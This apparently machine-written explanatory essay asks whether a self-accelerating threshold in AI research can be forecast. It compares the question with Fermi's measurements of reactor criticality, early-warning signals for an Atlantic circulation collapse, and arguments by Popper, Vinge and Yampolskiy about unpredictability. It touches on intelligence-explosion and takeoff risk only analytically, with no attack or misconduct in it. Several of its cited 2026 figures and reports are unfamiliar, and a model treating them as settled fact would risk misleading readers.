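# Forecasting a critical threshold in the growth of machine intelligence

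## What a critical threshold in AI growth would be

AI companies increasingly use AI systems to build their successors. Better systems may speed up research, and faster research may produce better systems. A critical threshold is the point at which this feedback becomes strong enough for progress to accelerate without additional outside inputs, such as more researchers or chips.

The idea of a critical threshold is older than the technology. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. The disturbance the neutron causes dies away if the pile is below critical size and keeps growing if the pile is larger. Turing asked whether a machine could be "supercritical" in the same way, with one idea leading to more ideas. The possibility of machines building better machines entered the discussion later.

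### What AI research consists of

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. Improving them requires ideas for better designs or training methods, code to implement those ideas, and experiments to see which work. It also requires compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run AI systems, which in practice means time on many specialised chips.

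These ingredients depend on one another. A researcher with a promising idea usually has to try it on a model first, which uses chips. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) works through a simple case in which researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally. In that case, the researchers would have to work about four times as fast to find improvements twice as fast with the same chips.

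AI now takes part in all of this, though unevenly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the work inside the company that makes the Claude models. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Claude also runs experiments well when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks for a faster version. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. (The size of the multiple depends on how much slack the starting code contains, so it does not carry over to full-scale training.)

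Choosing what to try next is harder to hand over to AI. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour and asked its models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

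### The feedback loop and Good's argument

A feedback loop is a process whose output increases its own input. Such loops are common in technology. For example, better computer chips run better chip-design tools. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes loops in which AI improves AI software, improves chip designs, or builds more chips with robots.

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

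The argument is weakest where it moves from a machine that "could design a better one" to an "explosion". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system may improve at general tasks without improving at the particular activities that hold research back, and that more research may not yield better systems. Even if better systems do speed up research and more research does yield better systems, this feedback loop alone doesn't determine how fast they improve. A savings account with a fixed interest rate also has a feedback loop, and it grows by the same percentage every year.

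### Four kinds of growth

Suppose some measure of AI ability stands at 100 today and at 125 a year from now. The table shows four ways it could change after that.

| Year | Linear (adds 25 a year) | Exponential (adds 25% a year) | Super-exponential (adds 25%, then 50%, then 75%, and so on) | Singular (500 divided by the years left until year 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
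| 1 | 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 150 | 156 | 188 | 167 |
| 3 | 175 | 195 | 328 | 250 |
| 4 | 200 | 244 | 656 | 500 |
| 5 | 225 | 305 | 1,477 | no finite value |

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the quantity always takes the same time to double, here about 3.1 years. In super-exponential growth, the percentage keeps rising. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, defines it exactly as growth that eventually overtakes every exponential, however steep.

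Singular growth is the extreme case, in which the quantity passes every finite value before a fixed date. In the last column, the first doubling takes two and a half years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years. The value is 5,000 after 4.9 years and 50,000 after 4.99. Mathematicians call the date a finite-time singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite; the equation must have stopped describing reality before that date.

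All singular growth is super-exponential, but the reverse is not true. The super-exponential column is larger than the singular one in years 2, 3 and 4, but its value is finite in every year, however far the table extends. Someone who saw only those early years would probably pick the wrong column as the singular one.

The kind of growth also depends on the scale used to measure it. Researchers mostly track AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by the share a model gets right. In SWE-bench, for example, a model is given a real software project and a bug report, and its repair is checked with the project's own tests. Since no score can exceed 100%, a flattening curve may only mean that the benchmark has run out of hard tasks. In chess, computer players have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating scale. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of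 strength, and on that measure the same improvement is exponential. Ord shows that changing scales in this way can change whether growth counts as super-exponential, but that singular growth stays singular, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

Writers disagree about which of these curves to call an "intelligence explosion", Good's phrase. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves the term for abilities that go to infinity in finite time. Forethought uses it for any feedback loop that makes AI progress very fast. Two people can therefore agree about the likely course of AI and still disagree about whether to expect an intelligence explosion.

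### Three meanings of "threshold"

A critical threshold in AI growth is the strength of feedback above which progress accelerates. Forethought states the test in terms of doublings. If AI does the research, and doubling the research effort more than doubles the output, then the next doubling has more than twice the effort behind it and arrives sooner than the last. If output less than doubles, each doubling takes longer, and progress slows even though the loop is still running. In the simplest equation, the threshold is crossed when a single ratio exceeds 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly defines "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI systems being enough to accelerate progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

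People also use "threshold" to mean the level of ability at which AI can do all of AI research with no human help. Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and says that its models have not yet reached that point.

Another kind of threshold is a sudden jump in what a model can do. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an essay accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for such jumps by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Their brains have much the same parts, and the main difference in gross anatomy is that the human brain is three or four times larger. Human brains grew gradually, yet only humans went to the moon. The essay suggests that AI may likewise lack one last piece, perhaps long-term memory, and take off once it has that piece. The argument rests on a single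 case, and the essay concedes that nobody knows which change in the brain mattered, so it cannot locate the corresponding threshold for AI.

Any of these can happen without the others. Full automation, for example, might not lead to sustained acceleration. Forethought expects progress to speed up when AI takes over the research, but thinks it may slow down again if the feedback is too weak. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a rough estimate of about 50% for the chance that the software loop can sustain acceleration by itself.

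Self-sustaining acceleration can also begin while people still do part of the research, because its definition requires only that progress can accelerate without more human researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it gets out of each unit of compute on those tasks. Improvement in either feeds back into research, but one is a poor substitute for the other. A model that counts only the amount of AI labour implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and the paper calls this implausible.

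People do even more of the work in a wider model. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy with several research sectors. Fully automating software research and only 5% of the other sectors produced a singularity within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Since Claude began to write most of the code at Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck.

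The human jump involved no feedback loop of the kind Good described, since no early human designed a more intelligent successor. Feedback can also pass its threshold without a jump. The same essay notes that adding a little uranium moves a reactor smoothly from slightly less than one new neutron per neutron to slightly more, with no change in the underlying mechanics. Similarly, an AI model released in the month the threshold is crossed might be only modestly better than the one before it.

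A constant speed-up is another separate case. In Ord's example, AI makes research ten times faster and then keeps it at that pace. The world would get a decade of progress every year, with most of the dangers that implies, but the curve would have the same shape as before, compressed in time. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for a speed-up of this kind. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when automation of the research is a plausible cause. Meeting it would not show that progress will keep accelerating, although Cotra thinks further acceleration is the reasonable expectation.

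### Whether, when, and whether anyone would know

Forecasting a critical threshold involves three questions, and evidence that answers one of them may be useless for another.

The most basic question is whether AI can reach such a threshold at all. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* says that, in the simplest model, this can be answered from the historical record. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than research effort, the returns to effort are high enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and the loop of AI improving AI will accelerate once AI supplies the effort. But the record comes from a period when people did the research and the supply of chips was also growing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that limits on compute for experiments, or on data for training,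 may slow software progress. Ability could also level off early because of some limitation in the AI that starts the process, which Ord lists as a possible ceiling.

When AI will cross the threshold is a separate question from what would happen once it did. Good held that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from an ultraintelligent machine, but was more guarded about the date. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes Good's judgement that such a machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, which counts against Good's timing but is very little evidence about the mechanism. To give a date, a forecaster needs to know how far away the threshold is and how fast AI is approaching it, and Good's reasoning supplies neither figure.

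Ord is pessimistic that anyone could recognise a crossing into singular growth at the time. Whether a curve reaches a singularity depends on its whole course, including the part that has not happened yet, so measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one assumes the form of the equation in advance. In Ord's view, such measurements still provide limited evidence, but the available measures of intelligence are rough and noisy.

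Events at Anthropic in 2026 suggest that it is hard to tell whether even a simpler threshold has been crossed. In November, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could not be more definite, even with access to private data and nearly four months after that date. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day as the review, reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

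That same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, while Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it.

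## How thresholds are forecast in physical systems

The first atomic pile went critical in Chicago in December 1942, and the physicists who built it had worked out in advance roughly which layer of bricks would take it past the threshold. They did this by measuring how strongly the pile multiplied neutrons while it was still too small to sustain a reaction. Climate scientists and ecologists can rarely measure anything like that in an ocean or a lake, so they look at how the system fluctuates instead. A system tends to recover more slowly from small disturbances when its stable state is about to disappear. The reactor forecast worked, but the best-known forecast from fluctuations, of a collapse in the circulation of the Atlantic Ocean, has not held up well.

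### Measuring a multiplication factor from below

In a nuclear pile, uranium atoms occasionally split by themselves and release neutrons. Each neutron may split another atom, which releases more neutrons, or it may escape from the pile or be absorbed by an impurity. The reproduction factor k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to in the next generation, and the critical threshold is k = 1. A bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so k rises as the pile grows.

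Below the threshold the pile still multiplies neutrons, but only by a finite amount. One spontaneous neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and so on. The total, counting the first neutron, is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

At k = 0.9 the total is 10, and at k = 0.99 it is 100. The count is hard to extrapolate because it climbs slowly for a long time and then shoots up. Its inverse, 1 − k, is much easier to extrapolate because it falls linearly as k rises and reaches zero at the threshold. Someone who plots the inverse against the size of the pile can extend the line to zero and read off the critical size before the pile reaches it.

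Enrico Fermi, who led the Chicago project, describes the measurements in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952). The team stacked graphite and uranium in layers about four inches thick. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre, where neutrons made it radioactive, and in the morning they measured its activity. A larger pile gives a higher reading even if its materials are no better at multiplying neutrons, so Fermi allowed for size by plotting the square of the pile's effective radius, divided by the activity, rather than just the inverse of the activity.

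| Layer | Foil activity (counts a minute) | Radius squared ÷ activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | grows without limit | – |

A straight line through the values for layers 29 and 36 reaches zero at layer 49. A line through the values for layers 47 and 51 reaches zero just before layer 55, and a line through those for layers 51 and 54 reaches it at about layer 56, where Fermi put the critical point. The early forecasts therefore placed the threshold several layers too early, which is the safer direction for an error, and they improved as the pile approached it. The team stopped at layer 57, where k was about 1.0006.

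Calculations made before construction were less accurate. The physicists had estimated k from smaller test assemblies, and Fermi later concluded that those estimates were too low by about 0.003 or 0.004. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Part of that gap was a deliberate safety margin. But even in a pile of infinite size, the best materials had a k of only about 1.07, so an error of a few thousandths could noticeably change the calculated critical size, a problem that measuring the pile itself avoided.

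Fermi also noticed that the count took a long time to settle when k was just below 1. By the formula, the count comes within 1% of its final value after 44 generations at k = 0.9, but only after 459 at k = 0.99. A builder who added layers too quickly would read the count before it settled and overestimate how far away the threshold was. The pile also changed slowly just above the threshold. With all the neutron absorbers out, its intensity doubled about once a minute, because a small share of the neutrons emerge late. The operators could hold it steady by moving a rod a centimetre or two.

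The same arithmetic applies to an epidemic. Its reproduction number is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. If that number is 0.9, one infected traveller leads to an average of ten cases, including the traveller. If it is 0.99, the average is a hundred. A forecaster can therefore estimate the reproduction number from the average size of past outbreaks, and an average of five cases implies 0.8. This estimate is much rougher than Fermi's because outbreaks vary widely in size. A reliable average requires many outbreaks, whereas one night's foil measurement averaged over a vast number of neutrons. People who hear that cases are rising may also stay at home, which lowers the reproduction number and changes the trend that the forecaster was extrapolating.

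### Reading a system's fluctuations

Researchers studying an ocean current or a forest often have a long record of some quantity that fluctuates around a normal value, but usually no count to invert. An early-warning signal is a statistical change in those fluctuations that can precede a tipping point, the threshold beyond which the system moves to a different state.

The basic model has two parts. Let x be the system's distance from equilibrium. A restoring force pulls x back towards zero at a rate κ, so that without disturbances x would shrink as exp(−κt). Random noise of strength σ keeps pushing it away again. Over a short time dt, the restoring force multiplies any deviation by (1 − κdt), which multiplies the variance by about (1 − 2κdt), while the noise adds σ²dt. The variance settles where the loss equals the gain:

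2κ × variance × dt = σ²dt, so variance = σ²/2κ.

Autocorrelation is the correlation between the value now and the value a time Δt later. Over that time, the restoring force multiplies the current deviation by exp(−κΔt). The noise that arrives in between is independent of the current value, so it averages out, and the autocorrelation is exp(−κΔt).

The next table sets σ and Δt to 1 and lets the restoring force weaken.

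| Return rate κ | Time to recover from half of a disturbance | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 50 | 0.99 |

When κ falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Researchers call this critical slowing down. Checking both statistics helps because stronger noise (a larger σ) also raises the variance but does not affect the autocorrelation in this model.

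To estimate from slowing down when a system will reach its threshold, a forecaster needs to know how κ approaches zero. Forecasters usually assume a fold (or saddle-node) bifurcation. The stable state is like the floor of a valley, and a nearby unstable state is like the top of a ridge. As outside conditions change, the floor and ridge move towards each other and the slope between them flattens, until they merge at the threshold and the valley disappears. Close to a fold, κ is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold. If conditions change at a steady pace, κ² falls in a straight line, which the forecaster can extend to zero much as Fermi extended his.

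Early results from the distant past looked good. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes one analysis of Pacific sediment cores as giving "an excellent prediction" of the shift, about 34 million years ago, from a tropical climate to a colder one with ice. But the analysts knew that this record ended in a transition, so the test could show that slowing down came before a known event but not how often it occurs without one following.

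### The forecast of an Atlantic collapse

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold deep water south, which keeps northern Europe mild. It also carries salt north, which makes the water there denser and helps it sink. *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt* describes a feedback in which a weaker circulation carries less salt north, which may weaken it further. Rain, melting ice and surface warming also tend to weaken the circulation.

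In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), the climate scientist Peter Ditlevsen and the statistician Susanne Ditlevsen tried to predict when this ocean circulation would collapse. Instruments have monitored it continuously only since 2004, so the researchers used a proxy: sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020, minus twice the average warming of the world's oceans. Within moving 50-year windows, the proxy's variance and autocorrelation both rose, and from about 1970 both were above their earlier range.

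They then estimated the date in two ways. The simpler method converts the variance into a quantity proportional to κ² and extends a straight line until it reaches zero, in 2057. The other fits the whole equation for a fold directly to the temperatures. It originally gave a similar date, with a 95% range of 2025–2095. In *Author Correction* (2025), Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen reported a mistake in the code that had moved this estimate by eight years. The corrected date is 2065, with a range of 2037–2109.

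Their analysis shows that the period for a useful warning would be short. With a 50-year window, the rise in variance becomes detectable about 60 years before the threshold. From about 20 years before it, a random push is likely to tip the system within the length of a window, so the signal no longer helps. More data would sharpen the estimate, but as the system slows down, successive values become more alike and each year of data adds less information. By their formula, a variance estimated from 200 time units of data has a typical error of 10% when κ is 1 and 32% when κ is 0.1.

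In April 2026, climate scientists and statisticians criticized the predicted date in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time* (Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues, 2026). They do not dispute that the circulation might collapse, or that its stability may already have declined. The fold equation always contains a tipping point, so fitting it to any record produces a tipping date. They replaced it with a slightly more general equation, cubic instead of quadratic, which can either tip or change smoothly. It fitted the same temperatures at least as well, and its best fit showed the circulation weakening with no tipping point. When they ran the original method on artificial records generated from this non-tipping fit, it still produced collapse dates, clustered around the middle of this century.

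The date range has problems even if the fold equation is right. A 95% range should contain the true date in 95% of repeated trials. Morr and colleagues simulated records with known tipping dates and found cases in which the original code's range almost never contained the true date. They trace much of this to a penalty in the fitting method, which steers the equation away from slow collapses. Without the penalty, the range becomes 2042–2834, or 2042–5108 with their improved version of the code. The lower limit hardly changes, but the upper limit moves by centuries or millennia. On that reading, the temperatures provide some evidence about how soon a collapse could come but almost none about how late it could come.

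The choice of data matters just as much. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen found that subtracting the global warming trend once, as earlier work had done, delays the estimate to 2123. Morr and colleagues report that the original analysis skipped a step in weighting the temperature grid and included cells covered by sea ice. After they corrected both, the record no longer passed the test for unusually high variance and autocorrelation. Early ships took few measurements, and the standard method of filling the gaps smooths out variation, so part of the rise in variance may only reflect better coverage. With other temperature datasets, the estimated dates spread over thousands of years.

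It remains unclear whether the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) is approaching a tipping point. Stefan Rahmstorf (2025), in *High-resolution 'fingerprint' images reveal a weakening Atlantic Ocean circulation (AMOC)*, argues that it may be, and that the circulation is probably at its weakest in at least a millennium. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) disputes that past weakening. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that the UN's climate panel found no abrupt collapse this century in any of the latest generation of climate models, though the panel was less confident of this than in earlier assessments.

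In June 2026 a workshop brought together 61 experts on the subject. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that they broadly agreed the circulation will weaken as the world warms, but were widely divided on whether it has weakened since about 1850 and whether it will tip under realistic conditions. They largely agreed that early-warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose in real-world application", partly because false alarms are a serious concern. This leaves the 2065 date with little support, though it does not make a collapse less likely.

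### Machine-learning classifiers

Variance and autocorrelation reduce a record to two numbers, while a machine-learning classifier can use the whole record. To build one, researchers simulate many systems, label each record by whether the system later tipped, and train a neural network to tell the two groups apart.

*Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) shows why this is attractive. It compares 50,000 simulated records of the Atlantic circulation that ended in a collapse with 50,000 that did not. The standard warning signals overlapped heavily between the two groups. Even the strength of the circulation, which usually fell before a collapse, did not separate the groups statistically until shortly before the collapse. Anyone relying on those signals would have missed many collapses or raised many false alarms.

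*AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025), a report on uses of AI in sustainability research, says that machine learning can detect tipping points in artificial data, but that researchers have scarcely tested it on real data. Success on simulated records shows that a classifier has learned the simulator. That success carries over to a real ocean only if the simulator gets the relevant behaviour right. Morr and colleagues raised the same difficulty about the fold equation.

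Half-and-half test sets also make a classifier look more reliable than it would be in use. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the records that tip and raises a false alarm on 10% of those that do not. In a balanced test, 90% of its alarms are correct. If only one real system in a hundred is about to tip, about one alarm in twelve is correct. Whether such a warning is still useful depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed events. In *From trends to optimized forecasts*, Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) recommend judging warning systems by those consequences, and only for predictions with a stated time limit, because a warning without one cannot be scored.

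Some methods also produce a date. *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (2026) uses reservoir computing, in which most of a neural network's connections stay fixed and training adjusts only the last step. The network learns how a system moves from one moment to the next, and the researchers then estimate the system's stability from what it has learned. Applied to sea-surface temperature and salinity, the method suggests a transition in the Atlantic around 2064 if the present trend continues. That is close to 2065, but the two forecasts are not independent evidence, because both extend a trend in conditions at the sea surface.

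### Tipping caused by noise or by fast change

All these warnings work best when outside conditions change slowly and the system stays close to its equilibrium until the equilibrium disappears. In that case, the pull back toward equilibrium weakens gradually and fluctuations grow, so an observer has time to notice. Two other kinds of transition give less warning or none.

A large enough random disturbance can throw the system over the ridge while the valley is still there. The return rate κ need not have changed beforehand, so there may be no trend to detect. In the fold model, the average wait for such a crossing rises exponentially with the height of the ridge. An observer who knows the height and the strength of the noise can estimate the risk per year, but can't predict when it will happen.

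Fast change in outside conditions can also cause tipping, because the system falls behind its moving equilibrium. In the climate model used in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026), the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) remained stable up to 5.5 °C of warming when carbon dioxide rose by only 0.5 parts per million a year. When carbon dioxide rose faster, the circulation collapsed at about 2 °C. Slow warming gave the deep ocean time to adjust along with the surface. Forecasters therefore can't look for a single temperature threshold in this model, because the threshold depends on the speed of warming. Du Plessis and colleagues note that a system may also pass its threshold briefly and return unharmed.

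Fast change also delays the warning. In *Predicting tipping points*, Lohmann (2026) simulated the fold equation 10,000 times while moving conditions quickly through the threshold. Averaged over all the runs, autocorrelation and variance rose sharply just before the system tipped, but well after it had passed the threshold. Someone watching a real system has only one record, and must first remove its underlying trend to see the fluctuations. Lohmann found that removing the trend also removes much of the signal.

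### What the methods require

Both ways of forecasting a threshold need a fixed set of variables whose meaning stays the same. Fermi's foil measured the same thing at layer 54 as at layer 15. For the Atlantic circulation, it is unclear which variable to watch. Lohmann points out that in several climate models, the volume of water the circulation carries shows no early-warning signal before a collapse, even though it seems the obvious choice.

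Such forecasts also need a known mechanism, because the mechanism determines which line to extend. The Chicago physicists knew how the neutron count depends on k, but the Atlantic forecast depended on a choice between two equations that fitted the record about equally well. Slowing down can also precede a minor or reversible change, and a researcher needs a detailed model of the system to find out which kind of change is coming. Lohmann calls this a catch-22, because much of the appeal of early-warning signals was that they seemed to need no such model.

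Forecasting a threshold also requires many comparable observations. Fermi's team took a new reading every night and could wait at any layer until the count settled. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found signals in a climate model up to 250 years before a collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. *Key drivers of large scale changes* cites an estimate that it would take 29 to 67 years of direct measurements just to establish that the real circulation is declining. In ecology, records of the necessary length and quality are rare, according to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), which also cites a large survey of field data in which threshold-like responses seldom appeared.

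Forecasts from fluctuations also require a stable state for the system to depart from. According to Du Plessis and colleagues, the system must approach the threshold slowly and in a consistent direction, the noise must be simple and small, and the system must be close enough to the threshold for the simple equation to hold. They add that it is often unclear how to check whether a real system meets these conditions. Most measures of AI ability have grown throughout their recorded history, so the method has no stable level to work from unless their growth rate is itself stable.

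## How open-ended, non-deterministic thinking differs from a physical system

AI growth meets few of the conditions that made Fermi's forecast possible. Several thinkers argue that even perfect measurements would not let anyone predict the growth of knowledge or the behaviour of a mind more intelligent than ours. Most of their arguments show that particular ideas and actions are hard or impossible to foresee. Forecasting a critical threshold requires less specific predictions about how fast ideas arrive and how much they speed up the search for more ideas.

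### Checking AI growth against the conditions

People who forecast physical systems work with a fixed list of variables, but AI researchers keep changing theirs because models reach top scores on old benchmarks and new models can do things nobody thought to test. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, another essay accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that engineers cannot predict a new system's specific capabilities before they run it. Someone monitoring the approach to a threshold therefore can't be sure their list includes the right quantity.

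Researchers know the mechanism only in outline. Better AI does more research, and more research produces better AI, but there is no established formula for forecasting the threshold, as there was in Chicago with 1/(1 − k). The human case does not help much either, since nobody knows which change in the brain set humans apart.

There is also only one history of AI. The website Farnam Street quotes the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that watching a single caterpillar, however carefully, will not reveal that it is going to become a butterfly. A forecaster who had seen other caterpillars change could predict it. AI research has some smaller histories to compare, such as progress in chess programs or image recognition, but people did most of the research in all of them, so none shows AI-driven research crossing a threshold.

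The remaining condition is a stable state. Since AI ability keeps growing, only its growth rate could be stable. Looking for critical slowing down in that rate would require a long record under steady conditions, but spending on chips and researchers has varied greatly.

If a system fails these conditions, it can't be forecast as Fermi did, by extending a measured line to a known threshold, but other kinds of forecast may still be possible. Epidemics fail some of the same conditions, and rough estimates of their reproduction numbers are still useful.

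### Popper on future knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper attacked theories that claim to have found laws of history, such as Marx's. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the reasoning in five steps, which begin like this:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
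3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The last two steps conclude that a "theoretical history" comparable to theoretical physics is impossible, and that the search for one is misguided.

The argument depends on its second step, which Popper defends by saying that we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow. This is close to a truism about the content of discoveries, since anyone who could describe next year's best training method would already have it, but it is much less convincing about their number or pace. A journal editor, for example, can estimate how many papers will arrive next year without knowing what they will contain.

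Popper had a different and weaker reason for doubting forecasts of pace. As McDonough explains, he thought the world resembles clouds more than clocks, so confidence in a social forecast fades as it reaches further ahead. How quickly it fades is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from case to case. Popper also conceded that his argument does not rule out all social prediction. It allows, for example, economic theories on which "certain developments will take place under certain conditions". The claim "if AI does the research and the returns are high enough, progress will accelerate" has this form.

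Popper's argument still matters when a forecast covers the pace of research rather than its content. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and limited food supply. Malthus was forecasting totals, not particular inventions, and the forecast failed because later inventions in farming changed the totals. Popper's argument therefore doesn't rule out forecasts of the pace of research, but it is a reason to distrust them when a single discovery could change that pace.

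### Minds more intelligent than ours

The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge came across a related problem while writing fiction. He proposed a story about the first human with artificially increased intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied, in a letter that LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* reproduces: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The underlying argument is that people can't predict exactly what a mind more intelligent than their own will do, because anyone who could would be able to do the same thing, and would then be equally intelligent.

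Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", which hid what would follow the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. The timing of that arrival was still open to ordinary forecasting. Based on the steady improvement of computer hardware, Vinge expected it within thirty years, and would have been surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030.

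In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turned the same idea into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

The proof has two weak points. It applies only to someone who predicts every decision, so it doesn't rule out a forecaster who is right about most of them, or about their combined effect. It also assumes that predicting a decision takes the same ability as reaching it unaided, but a person who runs a copy of the system on a second computer may learn what it will do without becoming any smarter. Yampolskiy accepts the first limitation, and writes that a system can be unpredictable in this sense even if statistical predictions about it are better than guessing.

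It can be possible to predict what someone will achieve without predicting how they will do it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a chess game between Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, and an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player can't predict Kasparov's moves, but can predict with some confidence that he will win. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city doesn't know each turn in advance, but knows they will get there. Both predictions depend on knowing what someone is trying to do and how good they are at it.

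Predicting an intelligent agent is different from predicting a random process. A thought experiment on LessWrong compares the chess computer Deep Blue with RandomBlue, an imaginary player that draws each move at random from the probabilities an observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves. The observer is equally uncertain about each player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably a good move that the observer missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

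The chess reply gives good support to the prediction that very able researchers, human or artificial, who try to improve AI systems will probably succeed. It gives less support to predictions of how fast they will do so. The passenger knows that the airport exists and that roads lead to it, but nobody knows how much improvement remains for AI researchers to find or how much effort each further step will take. Intelligence alone doesn't determine either. In noughts and crosses, a superhuman mind can only draw against a competent child, because the child already plays as well as the game allows. LessWrong notes this exception for simple, closed domains. AI research is not as simple as noughts and crosses, but it may run into limits that intelligence can't remove, such as the time an experiment takes.

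The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen, both of whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, have looked for things one could predict even about far more intelligent systems. They mention the laws of physics, which rule out some outcomes whatever anyone wants, and the economic pressures on competing agents. The critical threshold may also come while AI systems are still worse than people at much of the work, as the first section explained. Vinge's and Yampolskiy's arguments would then apply mainly to the period after the threshold that forecasters are trying to date.

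### Novelty that an observer can learn from

An open-ended process keeps producing things that an observer could not have listed in advance but can learn from. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines this precisely. An observer watches a system's output up to time t and predicts its output at a later time T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error of that prediction and E its average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

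- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a still later time T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that some later output will always be harder to predict. Learnability means that watching for longer makes any given future output easier to predict. A television showing random static isn't novel, because the observer soon learns the statistics of static and the prediction error stops rising. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, its output is novel but not learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

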